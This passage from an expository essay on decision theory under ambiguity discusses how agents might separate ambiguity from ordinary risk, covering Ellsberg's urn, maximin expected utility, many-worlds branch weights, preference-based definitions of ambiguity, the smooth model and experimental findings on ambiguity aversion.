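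Now suppose that only one child will survive, and each is equally likely to do so. The unequal plan gives that child an even chance of 100, worth 50 on average, compared with a sure 40. No living child would be worse off than a living sibling, so this kind of unfairness is no longer a reason to refuse the gamble.

Caul is like the chooser with two living children. It knows about the worldparts, and Soares classes it as a Bayesian whose utility depends on how its worst-off version fares. Percy can't justify his caution in this way, because his coin has only one bias. Unless a coin with the other bias also exists, there is no second Percy for him to treat fairly.

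### A universe that branches

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the most serious reason to think that such worldparts exist. A quantum state can combine several possible results of a measurement. On the textbook account, the measurement produces one of them at random. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this randomness, so that each result occurs in some branch of the universe, along with a version of the observer.

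Quantum theory also gives each branch a weight, the square of the size of a number called its amplitude. Under the textbook Born rule, this weight is the probability of the result. If every result with a weight above zero occurs, the weights need some other interpretation.

Soares thinks that someone who believes in these branches could reasonably value humanity's survival in at least one of them far more than its survival in additional ones. Suppose an agent assigns 100 units of value to humanity surviving somewhere, plus one unit times the total weight of the branches where it survives. Raising that weight from 0 to 0.01 is worth 100.01 units, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth only 0.01. In a single world where survival is worth 101 units, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1.01 units whatever the starting chance. The agent therefore treats quantum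 uncertainty differently from its own ignorance.

This agent cares about the best branches, while Caul cares about the worst, an approach Soares still considers crazy. The existence of all the alternatives gives an agent something new to have preferences about, but no reason to favor caution over optimism. Nearly everything physically possible also has some weight, so humanity probably survives in some branch whatever the optimistic agent does. In practice, its choices would rarely affect the 100 units unless it ignored branches below some weight, and it would have to choose that cutoff.

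### Weights as degrees of concern

An agent that averages over branches in proportion to their weights bets exactly as if the weights were probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality requires this averaging, and the philosopher David Wallace clarified and extended his proof. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) explains how the argument works.

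Suppose a particle will give the result "up" with weight 2/3 and "down" with weight 1/3. The proof first uses symmetry to show that results with equal weights should matter equally. An experimenter can then link the particle to a second system so that "up" divides into two results with weight 1/3 each, while "down" remains one result with weight 1/3. Each of these three equally weighted results should get a third of the agent's concern, so "up" should get two thirds. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't care how an experimenter carries out a measurement, so "up" must get two thirds of the agent's concern even without the second system.

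Someone who cares equally about every branch would object to the final assumption. If the direct measurement creates two branches and the indirect one creates three, the method matters to them. Greaves answers that branches have no definite number. Physicists can divide the same quantum state into branches in slightly different ways, which changes the count enormously but leaves the total weight of each result almost unchanged. This seems to be a good reply to anyone who wants to count branches, but it doesn't affect Caul, who only needs to know which results occur. Price describes a similar position, on which the agent must take into account every result with a weight above zero, whatever that weight is.

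Wallace defends the proof by arguing that a person about to split should feel uncertain about which version they will become. Greaves disagrees, because the person knows that each version will exist and has nothing further to discover. She thinks the person should care about all their future versions, each in proportion to its weight. In her example, someone has to decide whether to sign a form. If they sign, their version in the "up" branch has to eat olives, which they hate, and their version in the "down" branch gets chocolate. If they don't sign, neither version gets anything.

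Suppose the olives are worth −1, the chocolate 1 and going without 0, and the "down" branch has 90 percent of the weight. On Greaves's view, signing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the person signs. Caul considers only the version who eats the olives, and so refuses.

Once Greaves gives up uncertainty, she finds no compelling reason to assume that the method of measurement doesn't matter. She therefore thinks the proof doesn't show that everyone must care by weight, and she doesn't claim that Caul has made a logical mistake. She suggests accepting the principle without proof, as people accept that they should care about their own futures. That position is respectable, but it means the choice between averaging and guarding against the worst branch depends on the agent's values.

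Greaves's other argument is a stronger objection to Caul. Suppose quantum theory gives "up" a weight of 0.9, and physicists repeat the measurement 1,000 times. On the textbook account, a record of about 900 "ups" supports the theory, because the theory makes such a record probable. In a branching universe, every possible record occurs in some branch, including one of 1,000 "downs". Physicists therefore need a reason to give less importance to the low-weight branches, and Greaves conjectures that caring about branches in proportion to their weight provides one. If she is right, an agent that ignores the weights loses much of its evidence for quantum theory, and therefore its reason to believe that the branches exist.

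### Preferences that ignore the weights

Price asks why a low weight should make a person's suffering matter less. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to replace it with a copy of his other leg, and he accepts the small risks of surgery. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. Price is much less happy with this plan, and it doesn't reassure him that the legless man will be in another branch with a very low weight.

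Price explains the difference by asking why people usually discount unlikely harms. Before an ordinary operation, a patient gives little thought to the version of himself who wakes up worse off, because he is confident that this person will never exist. In a branching universe, the unlucky version certainly exists. Greaves allows that one can call a low-weight version equally real and still say there is "less of" him. Price doesn't see why that should affect how much that version's suffering matters.

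In *One world versus many*, the physicist Kent (2009) lists several rules an agent might use instead of averaging. The "Price-Rawlsian" ranks bets by how well its worst-off future self does, which is Caul's rule applied to branches. The "future self elitist" ranks them by how well its best-off future self does. Other agents go by the median future self, or by a vote among their future selves. Kent thinks each of these agents has a coherent aim and that calling them irrational is dogma.

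Some of the rules can lead an agent to accept a series of risks that it would refuse as a whole. Suppose an agent judges each option by the outcome for its future self at the fifth percentile, where only 5 percent of its future selves, by weight, do worse. Someone offers it money for each second it stands near a radiation source. Every second, the source kills it in 0.1 percent of the remaining weight. For any one second, the self at the fifth percentile survives and is richer, so the agent accepts. If it keeps accepting for an hour, it survives in less than 3 percent of the original weight, though it would have refused an offer for the whole hour. Wallace requires an agent's choices at different times to be consistent with each other, and would reject this rule. Kent replies that people's values change over time anyway, and that the rule works well enough when decisions are separate.

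The Price-Rawlsian avoids the trap by refusing any exposure that kills it in some branch. But almost every act probably leads to a terrible result in some branch, so most acts will tie on their worst result. Kent's rule breaks ties by comparing the total weight of the branches that share that result. If death is the worst result, the agent would presumably give up any pleasure to reduce the weight of those branches by one part in a trillion. Averaging has trouble with remote disasters too. In Kent's example, a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000.

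Kent also separates how much an agent should care about a branch from how strongly it should expect to see the results found there. He imagines advanced beings who run simulated universes. Whenever someone in a simulated universe presses a button, the beings replace that universe with two copies, one showing a 0 and the other a 1, and make all feelings three times as intense in the copy showing 0. The inhabitants have a reason to care three times as much about the 0 branch. But after many presses, most copies will have records with about as many 1s as 0s.

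This separation would let Caul use the weights to test physics and ignore them when choosing. But Kent doesn't think many-worlds theories can explain how to test physics, and he rejects them largely for that reason. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) argue in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* that his reasons for preferring a single world are logically flawed. Kent's examples of preferences don't depend on those reasons, since they concern what an agent could want if the branches existed.

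### Which uncertainties have worldparts

If Caul uses quantum branches as its worldparts, it guards against the worst case even in some gambles with known probabilities. Suppose a device sends one photon at a half-silvered mirror and records heads if the photon passes through and tails if it bounces off. Quantum theory gives each result a probability of one half, and few probabilities are better known. But in a branching universe both results occur, so Caul refuses any bet on heads that could lose, whatever odds it is offered.

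A sealed urn with an unknown mix of balls need not have any worldparts. If the urn holds the same mix in every branch, there is just one fact that Caul doesn't know. It can form a credence about the mix and gamble accordingly.

The tennis match changes in the same way. Caul originally accepted odds of 100 to 1 because it treated the players' abilities as ambiguous and an upset as ordinary risk. On the many-worlds reading, which player is better is a single unknown fact. But if quantum events can affect the match at all, each player loses in some branch, so Caul refuses to bet on either at any odds. These worldparts contain results instead of odds, so Caul has gone from the MMEU rule to maximin for everything that depends on quantum events.

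Ellsberg's urn shows how far this is from ordinary ambiguity aversion. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose a quantum device picks the ball, so that each ball is drawn in some branch, and Caul thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely. Bets on "red", "black" and "black or yellow" each lose in some branch whatever the mix. A bet on "red or yellow" wins in every branch only if there are no black balls, which has a chance of 1 in 61. Caul therefore values that bet at $1.64 and the other three at nothing. It prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", while most of Ellsberg's respondents had the opposite preference.

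Caul may also be unable to tell whether an uncertainty involves alternatives that really exist. If whoever filled the urn used the photon device to choose the colors, the urn holds different mixes in different branches, so its contents count as ambiguous. If a person chose the colors by hand, a quantum event in their brain might have influenced the choice. Caul would need to know the urn's history before deciding whether to gamble, even if that history had no effect on its credences.

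Another difficulty is that Caul can change its mind without learning anything. Greaves points out that after a quantum measurement, but before anyone reads the result, each version of the observer really is uncertain about which branch it is in. If Caul cares only about its own future, the result is now an ordinary unknown fact, so Caul would accept a favourable bet that it refused before the measurement. To avoid this change of mind, it has to keep caring about versions of itself that it will never meet.

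### Probabilities that no measurement could reveal

Quantum physics might also separate ambiguity from risk in a universe with no branches. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) treats the decay of a radioactive atom as chance, because quantum theory gives its probability. He asks whether some events are unpredictable in a stronger sense, so that nobody could reliably assign them probabilities. His main candidate is human choice, and he offers the idea as a way to think about freedom.

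The proposal relies on the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state. An experimenter can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a physicist needs many particles in the same quantum state to estimate the probabilities it gives to different results. Measuring a single particle gives only one result and usually disturbs the state. Aaronson calls a quantum bit a "freebit" if its state is itself uncertain in Knight's sense, and he looks for the source of this uncertainty in the initial conditions of the universe. If a brain amplified such states into decisions, an outsider might be unable to learn the probabilities of those decisions without damaging the brain.

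Aaronson raises some of the difficulties himself. One observer might be able to predict what another can't, so he considers the best prediction that physics allows without destroying the system. But it isn't obvious whether, for example, replacing each neuron with a microchip that does the same job, and then reading the chips, would count as destroying a brain. Nobody knows whether brains depend on quantum states in the required way, and Aaronson says he remains skeptical. If brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators, the proposal would be false.

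Aaronson also wants a definition strict enough to exclude the weather, which is chaotic but which forecasters can predict with well-calibrated probabilities. That standard might exclude people too, since a friend who knows nothing about someone's brain may still have a well-calibrated record of predicting their choices. He could answer that the friend's predictions might stop being well calibrated at any moment, but so might a weather forecaster's.

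A Bayesian would still use a single credence to bet on such an event, just as they would for Percy's coin. The ban on copying prevents the agent from improving that credence by experiment, but it is not a reason to assume the worst.

Aaronson's criterion also excludes the examples that made people want a rule for ambiguity. Someone could open Ellsberg's urn and count the balls, or test Percy's coin, without breaking any law of physics. An agent that used this criterion would therefore treat the urn, the coin and the photon as ordinary risks. If Aaronson is right about brains, it would guard against the worst case only when the outcome depended on someone's decision.

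## Reading the line off the agent's own choices

Economists who study ambiguity usually draw the line between ambiguity and ordinary risk by looking at what the agent chooses. Aaronson based the line on physics, and the earlier proposals based it on known chances, evidence or the presence of an opponent. If someone bets freely on one event but demands better odds on another that seems just as likely, economists infer that the person treats the second as ambiguous, whatever the reason. The line is then part of the agent's preferences, so two agents with the same evidence can draw it in different places without either making a mistake.

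An economist who knows that Percy follows the MMEU rule can work out his range of probabilities for heads from the prices at which he will bet on his coin. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Percy will pay at most 40 cents for it, because he judges the purchase by the prior that makes heads least likely. He will sell such a ticket for no less than 60 cents, because he would owe $1 if the coin landed heads and so judges the sale by the prior that makes heads most likely. His range is therefore 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with a credence of one half would buy below 50 cents and sell above it.

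### From preferences to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which they published in 1989, gives general conditions under which an agent's choices determine a set of priors. Machina and Siniscalchi list six conditions, of which four are standard:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- It isn't indifferent among all acts.
- If it prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, then it prefers some mixture of *f* and *h* to *g*, and prefers *g* to some other mixture of them.
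- If *f* gives a result at least as good as *g* in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much.

The other two are uncertainty aversion, which is a preference for hedging, and certainty-independence, which requires only that mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their ranking.

In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue for the standard axiom that certainty-independence weakens. Someone who gives the majority's answers about Ellsberg's urn prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Presumably they would rather toss a fair coin to choose between their two favorites than between the two bets they rejected. But either toss gives them an even chance of $100, whatever color comes out of the urn. "Something must give!" Raiffa wrote. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent doesn't have the presumed preference between the tosses. Black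 and "red or yellow" are both ambiguous, but a toss between them isn't, because a shortage of black balls lowers the chance of winning the first bet and raises the chance of winning the second.

The proof derives probabilities from these conditions. The agent's choices among lotteries with known chances determine a utility for every result, so an observer can write each act as a list of utilities, one for each state. The value of a list is the sure utility that the agent likes equally well. By certainty-independence, doubling every entry in a list doubles its value, and adding 10 to every entry adds 10 to its value. Uncertainty aversion then implies that the sum of two lists has a value at least as high as the sum of their values. Any rule with these properties takes the minimum of some collection of weighted sums. The fourth standard condition keeps the weights from being negative. A list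 with the same entry in every state has that entry as its value, so the weights in each sum add up to 1. Each set of weights is therefore a probability distribution, and these distributions make up the set of priors *C*.

For Percy, an act that yields *h* if the coin landed heads and *t* if it landed tails has the value

min(0.4*h* + 0.6*t*, 0.6*h* + 0.4*t*)

Uncertainty aversion makes the separate values of his heads and tails bets add up to −12 cents, even though the two lists added together give a sure 10 cents.

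### Different opinions behind the same choices

Only one closed, convex set fits the choices of an agent that follows the MMEU rule. But an observer who doesn't know which rule the agent follows can't be sure what the agent thinks about the coin. Ellsberg's weighted rule can produce Percy's prices, and so can a rule that applies Hurwicz's formula to expected utilities. The table shows how three agents could value the heads ticket.

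| Chances of heads the agent considers | How it combines them | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 (Percy) | Lowest only | 40 cents |
| 0 to 1, with a best estimate of 0.5 | 80% best estimate, 20% lowest | 40 cents |
| 0 to 1 | 60% lowest, 40% highest | 40 cents |

The three agents also want the same 60 cents to sell the ticket, and they agree about every other bet on the coin. Percy thinks he has reason to exclude a bias of 0.3, while the other two exclude nothing. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Ellsberg's rule is a special case of the MMEU rule, in which the agent moves every distribution in its set partway toward its best estimate. They use Ellsberg's urn to give a similar example for the third rule. An observer can therefore measure how cautious an agent is about the coin, but can't tell how much of that caution comes from its opinion of the coin and how much from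 its temperament.

### Two tests for ambiguity

In *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events* (2000), the economists Larry Epstein and Jiankang Zhang wanted a definition of ambiguity that an observer could apply without knowing the agent's rule. They point out that Savage's theory assigns a probability to every event. They think a fully subjective theory should use the agent's preferences to determine which events have probabilities as well as what those probabilities are.

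To test an event *T*, the observer finds two other events, *A* and *B*, that can't happen together or alongside *T*. The observer then offers the agent a choice between a bet on *A* and a bet on *B*. The bets have the same prizes, and both make the same payment if *T* happens. If changing that payment ever reverses the agent's preference between the two bets, *T* is ambiguous. *T* is unambiguous if no such change reverses any such preference and "not *T*" also passes the test.

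Yellow fails this test in Ellsberg's urn because changing its payment reverses most people's preference between red and black. Red passes for an agent that treats black and yellow alike, because that agent is indifferent between betting on black and on yellow whatever red pays. The event "black or yellow" passes too. An observer could tell from these choices that the agent treats red as ordinary risk, without knowing how many balls were red. Epstein and Zhang also prove that, under some further conditions, the agent's choices reveal a probability for every unambiguous event.

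An agent may treat two events as ordinary risk but treat their happening together as ambiguous. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colors, and the agent knows only that 50 are red or blue and that 50 are green or blue. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" each have a chance of one half, but blue, the event they share, could have any chance from 0 to one half.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, test preferences instead of events. An agent unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* if it would still prefer *f* after mixing both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. A preference for red over black fails this test. If a fair coin flip decides whether the agent gets its original bet or a bet on yellow, an agent that applies the MMEU rule over every possible mix of balls values the red mixture at $16.67 and the black one at $33.33,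 so its preference reverses.

Ghirardato and colleagues prove that, under all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions except uncertainty aversion, these preferences determine a set of priors. The agent unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* exactly when every prior in the set gives *f* at least as high an expected utility. An event is unambiguous if all the priors give it the same probability. Their approach can also compare two ambiguous bets. A bet that pays $100 on black is unambiguously better than one that pays $90 on black, even though nobody knows how many balls are black.

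The two tests agree about Ellsberg's urn but not about every agent. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and the agent applies the MMEU rule to all the distributions that give each box a chance of at least 1/9. It then values any bet at one third of its average payoff across the boxes plus two thirds of its worst payoff. Someone who was sure that each box had a chance of exactly 1/3, but gave extra weight to the worst result of any gamble, could make the same choices. The location of the prize is ambiguous under Ghirardato and colleagues' test, because each box's chance varies across the distributions, but unambiguous under Epstein and Zhang's, because the choices fit a single probability for each box. Machina and Siniscalchi, who discuss a case of this kind, say it may be difficult to decide which interpretation is correct.

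Both tests have other problems. *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?* shows that an agent with otherwise reasonable preferences can make Ellsberg's choices even among events that pass Epstein and Zhang's test. According to *Definitions of ambiguous events and the smooth ambiguity model*, the same test can also classify an event as ambiguous when only the agent's attitude to ambiguity has changed. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that their own test can't distinguish an agent that sees no ambiguity from one that sees it but ignores it. They also attribute every departure from expected utility to ambiguity, although experimenters have found such departures when people know all the chances. Someone who knows a coin is fair but dislikes gambling on it could appear not to know its chances.

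### Caution as a matter of degree

Percy gives no weight at all to the possibility that the coin favors him. The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, is less extreme. An agent with a credence *M(p)* in each distribution *p* scores an act by

Smooth score of *a* = Σₚ *M(p)* × φ(Σₛ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*)

The inner sum is the act's expected utility if *p* is correct. The function φ converts each expected utility into a score, and the outer sum averages the scores. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a possible loss lowers the average score by more than an equal gain raises it.

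Suppose Percy used this model and thought his coin's bias was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The heads bet then has an expected gain of −6 cents if the bias is 0.4 and 16 cents if it is 0.6. Let φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*), where *x* is in cents and a larger θ makes him more cautious. The second column of the table shows the sure gain, in cents, that has the same score as the bet.

| Strength of aversion (θ) | Only the bias in the outer sum | The bias and the toss in the outer sum |
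|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | −9.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | −36.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −43.1 |
| 1 | −5.3 | −49.3 |

He accepts the bet if θ is below about 0.097 and refuses it if θ is higher. As θ grows, the value he places on it approaches the −6 cents that the MMEU rule gives. He values the heads and tails bets together at 10 cents whatever θ is, because the pair pays the same under either bias. The smooth model can therefore reproduce Percy's original choices, as well as those of someone who dislikes the ambiguity but takes the heads bet anyway.

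It can also reproduce the majority's answers about Ellsberg's urn. In an example from Machina and Siniscalchi, the agent thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. If the prize is $100 and each dollar adds the same utility, a bet on red is worth $33.33 to this agent and a bet on black is worth $16.67. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth about $62.

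The smooth model softens Percy's caution, but it still needs two layers of uncertainty and doesn't determine which uncertainties belong in the outer one. Percy averages over the toss in the inner sum, where he treats it as ordinary risk, and over the bias in the outer sum, where φ makes him cautious. He could put the toss in the outer sum too, by replacing the two biases with two distributions, one in which heads is certain and one in which tails is certain. His credence in heads would still be one half, but the value of the bet would fall to the figure in the last column. With θ at 0.05, he would pay 36 cents to avoid the bet rather than 2 cents to take it.

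It also requires a credence in each distribution. If Percy thought every bias between 0.4 and 0.6 was equally likely, instead of only the two extremes, he would value the bet at 3.1 cents with θ at 0.1, so he would accept it. An observer would struggle to discover these credences. Machina and Siniscalchi report that Klibanoff and his co-authors acknowledged that bets on which distribution is correct may not be observable, and that the credences and φ generally can't both be worked out from ordinary bets.

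An experimenter can offer bets on the contents of an urn and settle them by opening it. Machina and Siniscalchi argue that the model then describes an agent that dislikes risk more when it comes from one source than from another. Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul developed this idea in 2009. Suppose the balls in Ellsberg's urn are numbered from 1 to 90, and the first 30 are red. A bet on red depends only on the number drawn, but a bet on black also depends on the colors of the other 60 balls. An agent might think that every possible coloring is equally likely, so that red and black each have a chance of 1/3, and still prefer to bet on red. This agent has a single probability distribution over draws and colorings, but it dislikes risk about the coloring more than risk about the draw.

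### How common Ellsberg's choices are

In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested 501 people in seven versions of a choice between two bags of 100 colored chips. Participants knew the proportions of colors in one bag, while the other held an unknown mix of either two or ten colors. They picked the winning color for the unknown bag before they heard about the bets, and they could inspect that bag afterwards, so the experimenters couldn't rig it. Everyone started with €20, and each person saw only one version.

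After the first choice, participants chose between the unknown bag and nine known bags with different chances. The point where they switched shows which known chance they considered as good as the unknown bag. For a bet with two colors, an ambiguity-neutral person would treat the unknown bag like a 50 percent chance. The experimenters classified participants as neutral if their switching point was consistent with neutrality.

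| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Neutral | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out neutral participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 chance of gaining €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 1/2 chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 1/10 chance of gaining €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 1/10 chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |
| 1/2 chance of gaining €10, otherwise lose €10 | 34.2% | 82.4% | 37.5% |
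| 9/10 chance of gaining €10, otherwise lose €10 | 58.0% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| 1/10 chance of gaining €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67.1% | 81.2% | 84.6% |

The first row is closest to Ellsberg's own examples, and 61 percent of those participants avoided the unknown bag. But their aversion was mild. The median participant considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48 percent chance, whereas Percy would settle for 40 percent on his coin. Among people who weren't neutral, most avoided ambiguity about a moderately likely gain or an unlikely loss, and most sought it for an unlikely gain or a moderately likely loss.

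This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion is not universal, but weaker evidence that it is rare. Someone with a slight aversion could have the same switching point as a neutral person, and the last column is based on groups of only 13 to 26 people. The version Kocher and his co-authors published in 2018 has a more modest title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.

Ellsberg had expected people to like ambiguity about unlikely gains. In his thesis, he imagined an urn with ten balls of each of ten colors and a second urn with the colors in unknown proportions. He thought many people betting on a single color would choose the second urn, because it might contain more than ten balls of that color. *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes* cites several experiments that confirmed this for chances between 10 and 30 percent, although one of them also found that unlikely ambiguous events became less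 attractive once people had experienced them. The MMEU rule can't explain a preference for the second urn, because if the agent treats the ten colors alike, the lowest chance it considers for any color can't be above the one tenth that the first urn offers.

Small changes to an experiment can also weaken Ellsberg's pattern. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a 1979 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, who varied the share of red balls in a 100-ball urn from 20 to 50 percent. Violations of Savage's axiom were most common at 33 percent, where the chances of red and black are hardest to tell apart. In three later studies, ambiguity aversion fell substantially, but didn't disappear, when people priced the bets one at a time instead of choosing between them. Other researchers have found the aversion among actuaries, insurance underwriters and executives, so professional experience doesn't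 seem to remove it.

### Two-stage lotteries and unfamiliar cities

People may dislike the smooth model's two layers even when they know every chance. Halevy tested this with four urns in a 2007 experiment, which found that aversion to ambiguity was associated with mistakes about compound lotteries. The first urn was half red and half black, and the second had an unknown mix. For the third, a random draw set the number of black balls, with every number equally likely. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. Anyone who multiplies the chances correctly should value the first, third and fourth urns equally, since each offers an even chance of winning.

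The strong association that Halevy found fits a model by Kyoungwon Seo, in which an agent that reduces compound lotteries correctly must be neutral toward ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi think one may want a model that keeps correct reduction separate from ambiguity neutrality. In 2015 Mohammed Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido measured attitudes to compound risks directly. Kocher and colleagues note that these attitudes, like attitudes to ambiguity, depended on how likely the event was. If many people treat a two-stage lottery with known chances as they treat an unknown urn, then the line in their choices separates one-stage lotteries from two-stage ones. A defender of the MMEU rule wants a different line, because an agent facing a two-stage lottery with known chances has no missing probabilities to guard against.

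Attitudes to uncertainty also depend on its source. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians at Berkeley to price bets on the future temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. Each city had two bets with a $100 prize, exactly one of which would win. On average, people would pay about $41 in total for the two San Francisco bets and about $25 for the two Istanbul bets. A general dislike of risk could explain why both totals were far below $100, but it would not easily explain why people were less willing to take either bet on the city they knew less about.

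In 2011 Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Placido and Peter Wakker proposed measuring such differences one source at a time. In their approach, a person can have ordinary credences about the weather in both cities but convert them into decision weights differently for each city. One person might give a credence of one half a weight of 0.45 for San Francisco and 0.35 for Istanbul. This describes the pedestrians better than a sharp division would, because both cities' weather is uncertain and people discount one more than the other.

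### An agent that hasn't decided yet

Suppose Percy doesn't know how much to pay for the heads ticket and asks an economist where he should draw the line. The economist asks what he would pay. If Percy says 40 cents, the economist tells him that his set of priors starts at 0.4, and if he says 30 cents, that it starts at 0.3. Percy wanted advice about the price, but the economist has only described his own answer back to him. This is the main objection to using the economists' view as a guide to choice. Economists can describe a line an agent has already drawn, but an agent still deciding where to draw it has no settled choices for them to describe.

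The conditions on preference do exclude some answers. If Percy offered 55 cents for the heads ticket and 55 cents for a matching tails ticket, he would pay $1.10 for a sure dollar, which no set of priors allows. He could correct his prices until they were consistent, but 30, 40 or 50 cents for each ticket would all be consistent.

Economists can reply that Savage also derived probabilities from preferences. Gilboa and Marinacci trace the method to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to de Finetti, who both defined a person's degree of belief by their willingness to bet because they didn't trust introspection to measure it. Gilboa and Marinacci add that an agent who accepts Savage's axioms has reason to adopt some probability but still has to look elsewhere to decide which one. A Bayesian who asked the same economist what credence to have in heads would get no more help than Percy did.

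This reply seems correct, and it shows that the objection isn't special to ambiguity. But neither agent has to rely on preferences alone. The Bayesian can look at past tosses or ask someone who has examined the coin, and Percy can use the same evidence to choose his set. Percy must also decide whether to average over the remaining uncertainty or guard against the worst of it. Savage's axioms require the Bayesian to average over everything, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions allow Percy to average, guard against every possible bias, or do anything in between.

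Experiments give some reason to doubt that Percy would find a stable answer if he treated this decision as a matter of taste, as an economist might, and imagined a few choices to discover his taste. Kocher and colleagues gave each participant one choice twice within about an hour. In the version closest to Ellsberg's, only 73 percent answered the same way both times. The figure was 88.5 percent among people who weren't neutral toward ambiguity, so some of the others were presumably indifferent. People also seem less averse to ambiguity when they price bets separately than when they compare them. If Percy would pay 48 cents for the ticket by itself but only 40 when he sees it next to a fair coin, his choices imply two different ranges, and he needs some other reason to choose between them.

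## How much turns on the line, and whether any line is less arbitrary than a single probability

Percy's trouble in settling on a range matters mainly if different reasonable ranges would lead him to different choices. A bet on Anabel's match against Zara shows that they may. The agent stakes $1 and wins $5 if Anabel wins. She may be the better player or the worse one, and she may have a good day or a bad day. The agent considers all four combinations equally likely and knows her chance of winning in each.

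| | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Anabel is the better player | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Anabel is the worse player | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If her chance of winning is *p*, the bet is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1 dollars on average, so it is favourable when *p* is above 1/6.

| What the agent treats as ambiguous | Lowest chance that Anabel wins | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | +$2.00 |
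| Her skill | 0.2 | +$0.20 |
| Her skill and her form on the day | 0.1 | −$0.40 |
| Everything, including the result | 0 | −$1.00 |

An agent that treats only her skill as ambiguous assumes she is the worse player but still averages over good and bad days, which gives 0.2. All four agents have the same evidence and agree on every number in the first table, but two accept the bet and two refuse it.

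### Adding detail

Suppose an agent treats every condition it has listed as ambiguous and the play itself as ordinary risk. If it lists only who is better, it accepts the bet. If someone then points out that players have good and bad days, it refuses, although the weaker player's overall chance of winning is still 0.2. If it then divides bad days into mild and severe ones, on which Anabel's chances are 0.15 and 0.05 if she is the weaker player, the bet is worth −$0.70 in the worst case.

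Further detail can never raise the worst-case value, because the chance under a coarse description is an average of the chances under a finer one, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. A Bayesian who splits its credence to match the finer description still values the bet at $2.00.

Weirich offers a partial remedy. He holds that maximin and the MMEU rule are consistent only if each state leads to a "basic" outcome, one whose utility stays the same however finely the agent divides the state. "Anabel wins" leads to a basic outcome, because the agent gains $5 whatever her form was, but "Anabel is the worse player" leads only to an average of 20 cents. An agent that follows this advice applies the rule to a set of chances that Anabel wins, and new detail matters only if it changes the set. But the bet depends on whether the lowest chance in the set should be 0.2 or 0.1, which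 the advice doesn't determine. An argument that one level of description is the right place to stop would settle this. The most detailed level is an obvious candidate, but Knight's puzzle about identical throws of dice suggests that the chances there might all be 0 or 1.

A less extreme rule makes the line less important. Ellsberg's formula takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. With equal weights, the bet is worth $1.10, $0.80 and $0.50 under the three lines that admit some ambiguity, so the agent accepts it under all three. The agent has to choose the weights, but only roughly, because it would accept under all three lines with any weight above one third on the best estimate.

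### The complaint against single numbers

A Bayesian will say that the agent should avoid this problem by using a single credence. Many philosophers think that a single credence is often arbitrary too, and prefer imprecise credences, usually represented by a set of priors. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives a good example of why people find them appealing. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics about such bags, and there is no symmetry from which to derive a number. A credence of 54 percent that the next object will be toothpaste seems as hard to justify as one of 18 or 91 percent. It seems more honest to give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent.

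James Joyce extends the complaint to cases where symmetry does suggest a number. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that can make any bias. One half looks like the natural credence in heads, but many priors are consistent with it, and they imply different probabilities for longer series of tosses. An agent that considers every bias equally likely assigns a probability of about 11 percent to getting between 45 and 55 heads in 100 tosses, while an agent that is sure the coin is fair assigns about 73 percent. Joyce objects that any single prior commits the agent to definite beliefs of this kind, which it has no evidence for. That is a real drawback, though an agent that had to bet on the number of heads would need some way to set a price.

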